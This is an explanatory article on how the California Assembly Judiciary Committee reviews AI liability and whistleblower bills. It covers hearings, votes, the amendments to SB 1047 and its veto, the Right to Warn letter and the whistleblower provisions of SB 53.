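# The California Assembly Judiciary Committee and Its Review of AI Liability and Whistleblower Bills

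## What the committee does and how an AI bill passes through it

The Assembly Judiciary Committee is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's Legislature. Its twelve members review bills that change civil law, meaning the rules on who may sue whom, on what grounds, and what the loser pays. Few AI bills are mainly about lawsuits, since most require companies to test, publish or disclose something. But those requirements need enforcement, and a bill that enforces them through a fine or a right to sue falls within the committee's jurisdiction.

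The Assembly Judiciary Committee is easy to confuse with two other committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Thomas Umberg chairs, does the corresponding work in the upper house. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs, handles technology policy. It covers privacy, data security, information technology and consumer protection generally, according to the *Standing Committees* page from Bauer-Kahan's office. Bauer-Kahan also sits on the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so she can vote on the same AI bill in both committees.

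### Jurisdiction and the basic legal terms

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Committee on Judiciary* page lists its primary jurisdictions as family law, product liability, tort liability, the Civil Code and the Evidence Code, excluding criminal procedure. AI is not on the list, but the committee reviews AI bills because of their enforcement clauses. A reader who knows four terms can follow most of the arguments about those clauses.

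Tort liability is the duty under general civil law to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. It applies even without an AI statute, so a person injured by faulty software that a company carelessly released can already sue for negligence. A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the state for breaking a statute, even if the violation hurt nobody. Under public enforcement, only a government lawyer, such as the Attorney General, may sue over a violation. A private right of action is a statutory right that lets an injured person sue without waiting for the government. The choice between these last two matters a good deal to companies because the number of cases under public enforcement depends on one office's staff and priorities, while a private right of action lets anyone with a claim and a willing lawyer sue.

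Bills that ban retaliation against workers who report a danger also come to the committee, because such a ban usually gives the worker a claim in civil court. The subject index in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2025 Bill Summary* (2025) lists a bill on automated decisions in the workplace under employment rights. It lists SB 53, the 2025 bill on frontier AI models and whistleblowers, under business and consumer protection instead, and AB 316, on the defences open to AI companies in court, under civil procedure.

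### Ash Kalra and the law on digital replicas

The chair is Ash Kalra, a Democrat whose 25th Assembly District takes in most of San José. Speaker Robert Rivas appointed him on 21 November 2023 (Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra, *Assemblymember Kalra Named Chair of Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Before that he had sat on the committee for seven years and chaired the Assembly's Labor and Employment Committee for five. He worked as a public defender in Santa Clara County for 11 years, and in 2016 became the first Indian American elected to the California Legislature. He was still chair, with Alexandra Macedo as vice chair, when the 2025–26 session ended on 30 November 2026. The next session convenes on 7 December, when the Speaker can make new appointments.

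Much of Kalra's own legislation concerns people with little bargaining power. In the past two sessions he has carried bills on consumer debt, eviction procedure and restrictive employment contracts. His AI law belongs with these. AB 2602, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, deals with contracts that let a studio or other employer use a digital replica of a performer, meaning a realistic computer-generated copy of the person's voice or likeness. Under the resulting section 927 of the Labor Code, a clause of this kind is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

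- it allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it lacks a reasonably specific description of how the employer intends to use the replica;
- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed or initialled document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers digital replicas.

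A clause is unenforceable only if it meets every condition of the test. If a voice actor signs away "all uses in all media" without a lawyer or a union, the producer cannot rely on that clause to generate a new performance. The same vague wording would be enforceable if the actor's lawyer had negotiated it and the contract had stated the terms clearly. The law therefore regulates how the parties reached the agreement more than what it contains. A vague clause is also enforceable if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the basic character of the original recording. Only the replica clause becomes unenforceable, and only for new performances from 1 January 2025 onwards.

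AB 1836, Bauer-Kahan's companion law of the same year, protects performers who have died. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film, other audiovisual work or sound recording needs the consent of whoever holds the rights, typically the heirs. If they don't get it, the rights holder can sue them for $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. The law has exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. AB 2602, by contrast, creates no penalty or damages, and a living performer invokes it when somebody tries to enforce the contract clause.

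### From referral to the vote

The Assembly Rules Committee must refer an Assembly bill before any committee can hear it on its merits. According to McCormick's *Before a California Bill Gets a Vote* (2026), a staff consultant handles the referrals and normally matches each bill to the committee whose field covers its subject. When the match is debatable, the decision goes to the Rules chair, Blanca Pacheco, who was also a member of the Judiciary Committee in 2024 and 2025. A bill that falls into two fields can get a double referral, which sends it to two policy committees in turn, each reviewing the part within its jurisdiction. SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic harm from very large AI models, went to the Privacy Committee and then to Judiciary. The second hearing can follow quickly. One Assembly bill cleared an earlier policy committee on 20 April 2026 and Judiciary, by 8 votes to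 3, the next day, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex.

Once a bill reaches the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the author's office fills in a worksheet. The committee's rules for 2025–26 require the author to state the problem in existing law, supply any supporting studies, and list known supporters and opponents. The chair normally will not schedule a first hearing without the worksheet. The chair may also refuse to let members consider a report or statistic that reached the committee less than seven days before the hearing.

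Staff lawyers use this material to write the committee analysis, which sets out existing law, what the bill does, the issues it raises, proposed amendments, and who supports or opposes it. The analysis generally becomes public one working day before the hearing, although the bill's author and the committee members see it earlier. Letters of support and opposition are due seven days before the hearing, so an outside organisation has to take its position before the staff's criticisms and proposed amendments are published.

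Those changes are often the most important part of the process. An author who wants to make substantive amendments on their own initiative must submit them at least eleven days before the hearing or risk a postponement. The author, the chair and staff negotiate the amendments that the committee wants, and the public usually learns of them afterwards. The transcript of 2 July 2024 in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) has two examples, both from bills by Senator Steven Glazer. On SB 827, which gave more power to the inspector general of the Bay Area's BART rail system, Glazer announced that he accepted the committee's amendments on employees' rights to union representation. Three unions then withdrew their opposition. On SB 1287, about conduct on university campuses, he and Kalra had agreed on two wording changes, one of which limited campus speech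 restrictions to "content neutral" ones. Glazer thanked the staff for working on the bill through the weekend.

The hearing is short. Each side gets two main witnesses with about two minutes each, and everyone else may give only a name, an organisation and a position. Bills without written opposition can skip testimony if they go on the consent calendar, a list that members approve together. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for 2 July listed 20 bills, two of them proposed for consent, with SB 1047 tenth. On 30 June 2026, the committee spent nine minutes on SB 1159, on AI transparency and governance, and thirteen on SB 947, on automated decisions in employment, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* listing. Nobody could work through the detail of an AI statute in that time, which is one reason the analysis and the earlier negotiations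 matter so much.

A bill needs seven votes to pass, a majority of all twelve members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Without a quorum, the committee can hear testimony as a subcommittee but has to vote later. Kalra opened hearings without a quorum on 2 July 2024 and 23 June 2026, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026).

If a bill falls short of the votes it needs, its author or any member can ask to leave it "on call" before the chair announces the result. The chair then reopens the roll later in the day so that absent members can vote and those who have already voted can change their votes. The call must end by adjournment. For example, if six members vote aye, two vote no and four are absent, the author has until then to find the seventh aye needed to pass the bill. After a defeat, the committee may grant one reconsideration,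 also by majority vote.

A bill that passes Judiciary and would cost the state money goes next to the Appropriations Committee, which examines its fiscal effect, and from there to the floor. The bill that passed Judiciary on 21 April 2026 was amended again in Appropriations and passed that committee on 14 May by 10 votes to 4. Under Judiciary's rules, an author must notify the committee of substantial later changes, and the bill may have to return to it.

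### How often the committee stops a bill

Committee staff publish a count of what happened to the bills that the Rules Committee sent them. The figures here come from the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* and its 2025 successor.

| Outcome | 2023–24 session | 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the committee | 513 | 306 |
| Became law, or passed as a resolution | 286 | 157 |
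| Vetoed by the Governor | 37 | 17 |
| Died in the committee (2025: still waiting there) | 38 | 18 |
| Failed in a committee vote | 2 | 1 |
| Failed or died elsewhere | 150 | 8 |
| Still alive elsewhere in the Legislature | none | 105 |

Two of these numbers differ from the totals staff printed. For 2023–24, staff listed 34 Assembly bills and 4 Senate bills as having died in the committee but printed a total of 30, and only 38 makes the column add up to 513. For 2025, they listed one failed Senate bill but printed a total of zero. The two columns are also not comparable because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session, and many bills carried over into 2026.

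The Judiciary Committee ended 40 of 513 bills in 2023–24, or about 8 per cent. Only 2 of the 40 lost a vote, and the other 38 died without losing one. McCormick writes that a double referral tends to amount to a rejection, which seems too strong given these totals, at least for Judiciary's part in it. The figures are not conclusive, because staff do not count double-referred bills separately.

SB 1141 was one of the two that lost. The bill, by Republican Senator Roger Niello, concerned mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties to a lawsuit settle. California courts could then order a case into mediation only if the sum in dispute was $50,000 or less, and Niello wanted to raise the limit to $150,000. The Judicial Council of California told Kalra in *Senate Bill 1141 (Niello), as amended June 5, 2024* (2024) that it supported the change. Business groups also supported it. The Consumer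 Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the original bill, according to Advocate's *Shaping civil-procedure legislation in Sacramento*. The Senate had passed the bill by 38 votes to none. On 2 July 2024, the same day that SB 1047 was on the agenda, the Assembly Judiciary Committee gave it two ayes and six noes, with four members absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1141* page. Leaving the bill on call could not have saved it unless someone changed sides, because ayes from all four absent members would have brought the total to only six, too few to pass it.

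The following year the committee wrote its own mediation bill, AB 1523. It set the limit at $75,000, half of Niello's figure, and let a judge order mediation only when the case already had a trial date and no disputes over evidence-gathering remained, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The Daily Journal's *Assembly bill would raise mediation cap, add safeguards* (2025) reported that the members passed it unanimously in May 2025. It became law that October.

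A chair can also stop a bill by never scheduling it. Kalra did this in 2026 to another Niello bill, SB 84, which would have given small businesses 120 days to fix disability-access violations before anyone could sue them. *Most California senators supported this ADA lawsuit bill. It died anyway* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that senators had approved it overwhelmingly, and that Kalra gave it no hearing because Niello would not accept the committee's amendments. Here too the committee preferred another bill, AB 649, which it had helped Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal shape. AB 649 offered businesses longer protection from lawsuits, but only if they paid for an inspection and corrected what it found. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist whose client supported SB 84, told Wolffe that chairs rarely do this to a bill from the other house. The committee's count supports this, since only 4 of the 159 Senate bills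 assigned in 2023–24 died there without a losing vote. Niello asked Kalra to let both bills go forward and leave the choice to the Governor, but Kalra called his persistence "bullying".

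## SB 1047: penalties and enforcement by the Attorney General

On the day it voted down Niello's mediation bill, the Assembly Judiciary Committee also heard SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release, and let the state seek penalties from developers that did not. It had already passed the Senate 32–1 and the Assembly Privacy Committee 8–0. Its sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice.

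### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to a "covered model". In the version before the committee, reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), this was a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A large computing cluster, as the bill defined it, could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. According to information from Wiener's office, every model that existed in mid-2024 fell below the threshold.

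A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could change the computing thresholds every year, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure.

The duties all concerned "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
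- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would commit a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity.

Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere did not count.

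Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical certainty. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add reasonable safeguards, and ensure as far as reasonably possible that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

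Other duties continued after release. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also required cluster operators to check who their customers were, regulated how operators and developers set prices, and created a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

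### The committee's analysis

Alison Merrilees and Nicole Larson, who wrote the committee analysis, told members that the "vast majority" of all this lay outside their jurisdiction and that the Privacy Committee had dealt with it two weeks earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a letter in which employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks as grave as human extinction. Merrilees and Larson identified civil penalties, whistleblower rights, and guidance to the courts on jury instructions as the subjects for the Judiciary Committee.

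Their several pages on the dangers of AI are the weakest part of their work. For example, they described the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack as using AI, although it spread through an ordinary flaw in Microsoft Windows. Their legal criticisms were more careful. They found the punitive damages clause confusing. They also objected that the bill directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities", or hold a parent company liable for what its subsidiary owes, but gave no legal standard for doing so.

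The amendments Wiener worked out with the committee replaced the whole enforcement section. The new text listed the unlawful acts and specified who could sue over each. The Attorney General could enforce any part of the bill, and the Labor Commissioner could enforce the whistleblower clause when a violation also broke the Labor Code. A court could look past the corporate structure only if affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged it to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The new text also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

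The enforcement section changed again in August. The table sets the three versions side by side.

| | Privacy Committee, 18 June | Judiciary Committee, 2 July | Final bill, 22 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Attorney General | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner on whistleblower violations | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for a developer's first and later violations | 10% and 30% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% and 30% of the cost of computing power used in training | Same as 2 July |
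| Harm needed for that penalty | None stated | None | Death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Orders to shut down or delete a model | Only after harm or with an imminent risk | Only after harm or with an imminent risk | Not mentioned; injunctions available without a harm condition |
| Damages | For people harmed | Monetary and punitive | Monetary and punitive |

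Under the June version, a court could impose at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one if the model cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour. The bill had already switched the basis for penalties from development cost to computing cost before it reached Judiciary. The switch lowered the maximum for any developer with other large expenses. If a company spent $100 million on computing and $40 million on data and equipment, its maximum for a first violation fell from $14 million to $10 million. Computing cost was probably easier to prove, since a court could use market prices instead of relying on the company's accounts.

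A $10 million penalty is only 2 per cent of the $500 million in damage that could count as a critical harm, so a company facing a large claim would have worried more about damages than about the penalty. The Attorney General could also ask for punitive damages, which existing law allows when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Neither the July text nor the final one specified how damages won by the Attorney General would reach the victims.

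The bill also required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions, the standard explanations of the law that a judge reads to jurors. The Judicial Council could adopt them or not. Staff thought the bill's list of factors was too technical, and the amendments loosened it. The final bill dropped the drafting requirement but kept much of the list as considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was whether the developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models.

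### The hearing and the vote

Wiener opened by accepting the amendments. According to the CalMatters transcript, he then spent much of his time on what the bill would not do. He told members that it would not send developers to prison for honest mistakes, because perjury requires an intentional lie. He was right about perjury, but the Senate Appropriations Committee had allowed for some convictions, estimating that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on extra incarceration.

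Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, testified that technical research could not make AI safe without government policy. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said that almost every major AI company had promised similar measures at a summit in Seoul about a month earlier. Gandhi compared the moment to the early years of social media, when nobody asked Facebook to study the effects of its algorithms.

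Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill made developers guarantee they would prevent harms that other people might cause. She compared it to making the designer of an engine certify that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with it. Wiener replied that car and aircraft makers already have to design for safety, even though drivers and pilots can still misuse their products. The bill's text supports Wiener on the guarantee, since it expressly said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. But Bennett was right that developers would have had to plan for misuse by others, because the bill covered models that enabled a critical harm as well as models that caused one.

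Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the data company Databricks, told the committee that the bill used hypothetical tests to regulate hypothetical risks. He said it would discourage Californians from building open models, which anyone can download and modify, and predicted that within a year everyone would be using open models from overseas, probably from China. He wanted the state to fund research into better tests first, and expected public and commercial pressure to make companies use them.

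Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether voluntary promises were enough when the harms could be catastrophic. Stoica answered that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that by the time government did regulate them, in the 1960s, a massive number of people had died. Hendrycks added that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI, and that safety staff had left OpenAI in large numbers. The exchange showed a weakness in each side's case. Stoica had no way to make a company run a test it didn't like, and Wiener was asking companies to pass tests that scientists had not finished developing.

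Kalra asked what would happen to developers of open models. Wiener said they would not need to be able to shut down copies that had left their possession, and that someone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough would become responsible for the result. Joe Patterson supported testing but thought the penalties might be too heavy for something companies were only starting to do. Wiener answered that the Attorney General lacked the staff to sue often and had filed very few cases under the state's housing laws. This may have reassured Patterson, but it also meant that a developer who broke the rules had a fair chance of never being sued.

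Wiener also described the bill as narrower than it was. He told the committee that only the Attorney General could sue, but the amendments he had just accepted gave the Labor Commissioner a role too. More importantly, he told Patterson that a suit would require both a failure to follow the bill and a catastrophic harm. The July text allowed the percentage penalty for a violation alone, so a company that skipped a required test could have owed millions of dollars even if its model had hurt no one.

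A Senate staff analysis from the spring listed nine opponents of the bill, all trade or industry groups. By 2 July the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed more than 150, many of them small companies that had joined a letter from Y Combinator, a start-up investor. IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Google opposed it unless it was changed, and Meta registered "concerns". The committee listed just under 50 supporters, including the Service Employees International Union in California, Consumer Watchdog, the Future of Life Institute and several AI safety research groups.

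Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, offered to support the bill if it included a limited private right of action for people harmed in critical safety incidents. The committee did not add one. CalMatters published two versions of the Judiciary analysis. One attributes arguments against the bill to Microsoft, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley AI Research Lab. The other, apparently a correction, omits those names. Neither version lists any of the three among the registered positions.

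The committee passed the bill 9 to 1. Kalra, Bauer-Kahan, Connolly, Isaac Bryan, Matt Haney, Brian Maienschein, Tina McKinnor, Blanca Pacheco and Eloise Gómez Reyes voted yes. Diane Dixon voted no, and neither Patterson nor Kate Sanchez recorded a vote.

### Whether existing tort law already went further

Patterson asked Wiener why the state needed to give the Attorney General a new power if people could already sue. Wiener replied with his main defence of the bill. He argued that because anyone harmed by an AI model of any size could sue its developer under tort law, the bill's liability was "profoundly more narrow" than what companies already faced.

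Such a suit would start from section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law in its analysis of SB 1047. The section makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and it has no exception for software. Merrilees and Larson similarly thought existing law "would seem flexible enough" to let an injured person recover from a careless developer, "at least in theory".

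Their caution was sensible, because the right to sue doesn't make a plaintiff likely to win. A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury. Section 1714(a) helps with the duty, but proving that a developer fell short was harder because in 2024 there was no settled legal standard for how a careful company trains and tests a frontier model. A plaintiff would have needed experts to argue over what the company should have done, and the company would have held most of the evidence.

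Causation is even harder to prove when someone else misuses the model. Wiener told the committee that if a person used a model to burn down a building, the owner could sue both the arsonist and the developer. The developer would answer that the arsonist chose to commit a crime and could have learned the same thing from a library. A court would have to decide how foreseeable the misuse was and how much the model contributed. The owner might win if the model's output was detailed and difficult to find elsewhere, but I would not expect the claim to succeed if it was only common knowledge.

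Open models make the argument less predictable. Their developers cannot recall a downloaded copy or see who uses it, and someone else may have removed the safeguards before the harm occurred. That gives the developer a further defence. But the developer knows before release that it cannot recall the model, so a jury could reasonably expect it to take more care. Wiener conceded that companies would contest these cases and that the law was still developing.

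His comparison therefore holds for who could sue, which models the law covered and what injuries counted, but not for timing. Tort law generally requires an injury before anyone can recover damages, whereas the July version of SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek a penalty before one occurred. That difference matters most for the disasters the bill addressed, because a developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a mass-casualty event.

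The bill could also have made private suits easier to win, even without a private right of action. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. SB 1047 expressly preserved other legal remedies, so a victim could have tried to invoke this presumption. The required protocols and test records would have supplied evidence, and the duty to make a model's actions traceable would have helped prove causation. Assembly staff later wrote, accurately, that the bill did not alter the basic rules of tort liability, but it might have helped plaintiffs under those rules by giving them a standard to cite.

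### The August amendments and the veto

The bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee by 11 votes to 3, and the Assembly amended it heavily in August. The amendments removed the pricing rules and the Frontier Model Division. State officials had expected the division and its supervising board to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Developers would now send their reports to the Attorney General. The amendments also replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance, and the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". A fine-tuned model would count as a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million in computing power.

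Enforcement moved closer to what Wiener had described in July. The percentage penalty now applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, even if the harm was not catastrophic, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt. Cluster operators and auditors faced much lower penalties, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

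The amendments made some duties stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish their safety protocols with only limited redactions. The Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that the amendments helped open-source developers, but it still considered the penalties too risky for AI businesses. San Francisco Mayor London Breed also opposed the bill. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August.

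Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its thresholds, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model, such as in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

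The criticism of the thresholds was partly justified. Under the final bill, state regulators could have lowered the computing threshold, but they could not have extended the rules to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. His point about basic functions is less convincing, because the bill's safety duties concerned critical harms and had little to do with everyday uses of a model.

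Newsom did not object to the penalties or to enforcement by the Attorney General. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors". Overriding his veto required two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly's 48 ayes for the bill were six short of the 54 needed. The Legislature did not override the veto. Wiener had told Patterson in July that legislators had not overridden one in almost half a century.

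## Protection for AI workers who report dangers

Newsom's veto also ended SB 1047's whistleblower protection, which would have barred developers from silencing or punishing workers who reported dangers. Few people had objected to that part of the bill. Wiener included similar protection in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Both bills added to a general law that already protected most California employees, but only when they reported something illegal.

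### What the Labor Code already covers

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code applies to public- and private-sector employees in every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it does not apply to independent contractors, although a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

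The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but journalists are not on the list.

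An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This rule helps employees because the employer usually holds the evidence about its own motives. An employer that loses may have to reinstate the employee, pay lost wages, and pay a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

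The law has a gap when a worker reports a danger that involves no legal violation. Suppose that in 2024 a safety engineer found that an unreleased model gave expert help with making a dangerous virus. Her managers decided to release it anyway, she sent the test results to the Attorney General, and the company fired her. No California statute required the company to run the test or act on the result. She would have had no claim under section 1102.5 unless she reasonably believed that the release would break some other law, while an accountant fired by the same company for reporting tax fraud would have had one.

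Business groups denied that this gap needed a special law. In a joint letter reprinted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations pointed to section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of unsafe working conditions, and to the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither would have helped the engineer much, because section 6310 covers hazards at work and the whistleblower protection in Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers fraud and securities violations at public companies. The groups had a better argument about clarity, since both sides know roughly which reports are protected when a law is tied to illegal conduct, whereas researchers often disagree about what counts as a danger.

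### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI workers pointed out the same gap shortly before the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

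On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of whom were still at OpenAI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

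- not to use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding earned shares;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former employees discuss risks openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

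A legislature could write the first two into employment law fairly easily. The last is much harder, because companies have legitimate secrets and an employee may misjudge whether the other channels have failed. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 gave workers a right to go to the press.

### How the committee widened SB 1047's clause

In the committee analysis, published by CalMatters, Merrilees and Larson asked whether whistleblower protections should "be specific to AI". They noted that the clause then in the bill mostly repeated existing law. It protected employees who reported that a developer was breaking the bill's safety requirements, but not those who reported risky behaviour that broke no law. They quoted the open letter and suggested that the protection should be broader. This amounted to a qualified yes to their question, since a clause written for AI companies would add little if it covered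 only illegal conduct.

The committee's analysis was less reliable on the Constitution. It stated that the First Amendment in some circumstances protects private as well as public employees who speak about misconduct. But the amendment restrains the government, so an OpenAI employee generally cannot use it against OpenAI. Workers at private AI companies depend on statutes, so the wording of this clause mattered more than the analysis implied.

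The amendments also protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The protection covered reports about models too small for the bill's other safety rules. Developers could not use employment contracts to block such reports, and employees who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a preliminary order to stop it.

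The bill also defined "employee" broadly to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage a model's hazardous capabilities. Developers and their contractors had to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who made a report, and keep records for seven years. The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner could make a worker's complaint public if they thought this served the public interest.

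### The working group and the 2025 hearing

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of frontier-model experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called for more transparency from AI companies, an incident reporting system, and stronger whistleblower protection. They observed that an action can create a clear risk and violate company policy without breaking any law, which is the same gap the open letter identified. They therefore wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps using the idea of good faith found in cybersecurity rules, but they did not recommend a particular statute. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, quoted this passage in a support letter that the California Legislature reprinted.

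Wiener presented SB 53 to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 1 July 2025. It then contained only the whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Wiener told members that these parts of SB 1047 had not been "at the center of the controversy". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, explained that employees who reported violations already had the remedies in the new bill, but few rules applied to advanced AI, so employees had little to report as a violation. Nobody spoke against the bill, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's transcript.

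The main criticism came from Bauer-Kahan, a supporter, who said the committee analysis had given reasons to broaden the clause and asked why a danger had to threaten a hundred people before an employee could report it. Kalra agreed that the whistleblower provisions needed "fine tuning" and expected the Privacy Committee to continue the work. The committee passed the bill 12–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Diane Dixon, who had cast the only vote against SB 1047, voted for SB 53 and called the whistleblower protection "really important".

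That unanimous vote covered only part of the eventual law, because Wiener added the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents after the hearing, along with penalties for companies that ignored them. The Privacy Committee approved the larger bill 10–0 in July. When Wiener amended it heavily again in September, the Assembly sent it back to the Privacy Committee, which passed it 12–1, and the full Assembly then approved it 59–7, according to Plural Policy (2025). The Judiciary Committee, which normally reviews civil penalties, never held a hearing on these.

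### What SB 53 requires of AI companies

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since then.

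A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, although smaller developers can give less detail. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

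SB 53 does not require models to pass specific tests, so it is much weaker than SB 1047 in this respect. Anthropic supported it partly for that reason, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The company also argued that without SB 53, competition could tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety work.

Breaking one of these requirements is illegal, so Section 1102.5 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reasonably believes that the company has failed to report an incident or follow its published framework, and who reports this to the authorities. If the engineer in the earlier example worked for a large developer that had promised in its framework not to release a model with that test result, she would now have a claim, and so would a colleague in sales who saw the same result and reported it.

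### Reports of dangers that break no law

If the framework allowed the release, the engineer would need the new protection in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. That section covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer would probably qualify, but her colleague in sales would not. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition could extend to anyone who works on information security, because some thefts of a model count as critical safety incidents. A court could instead read the definition narrowly to include only the specialists who deal with catastrophic risks.

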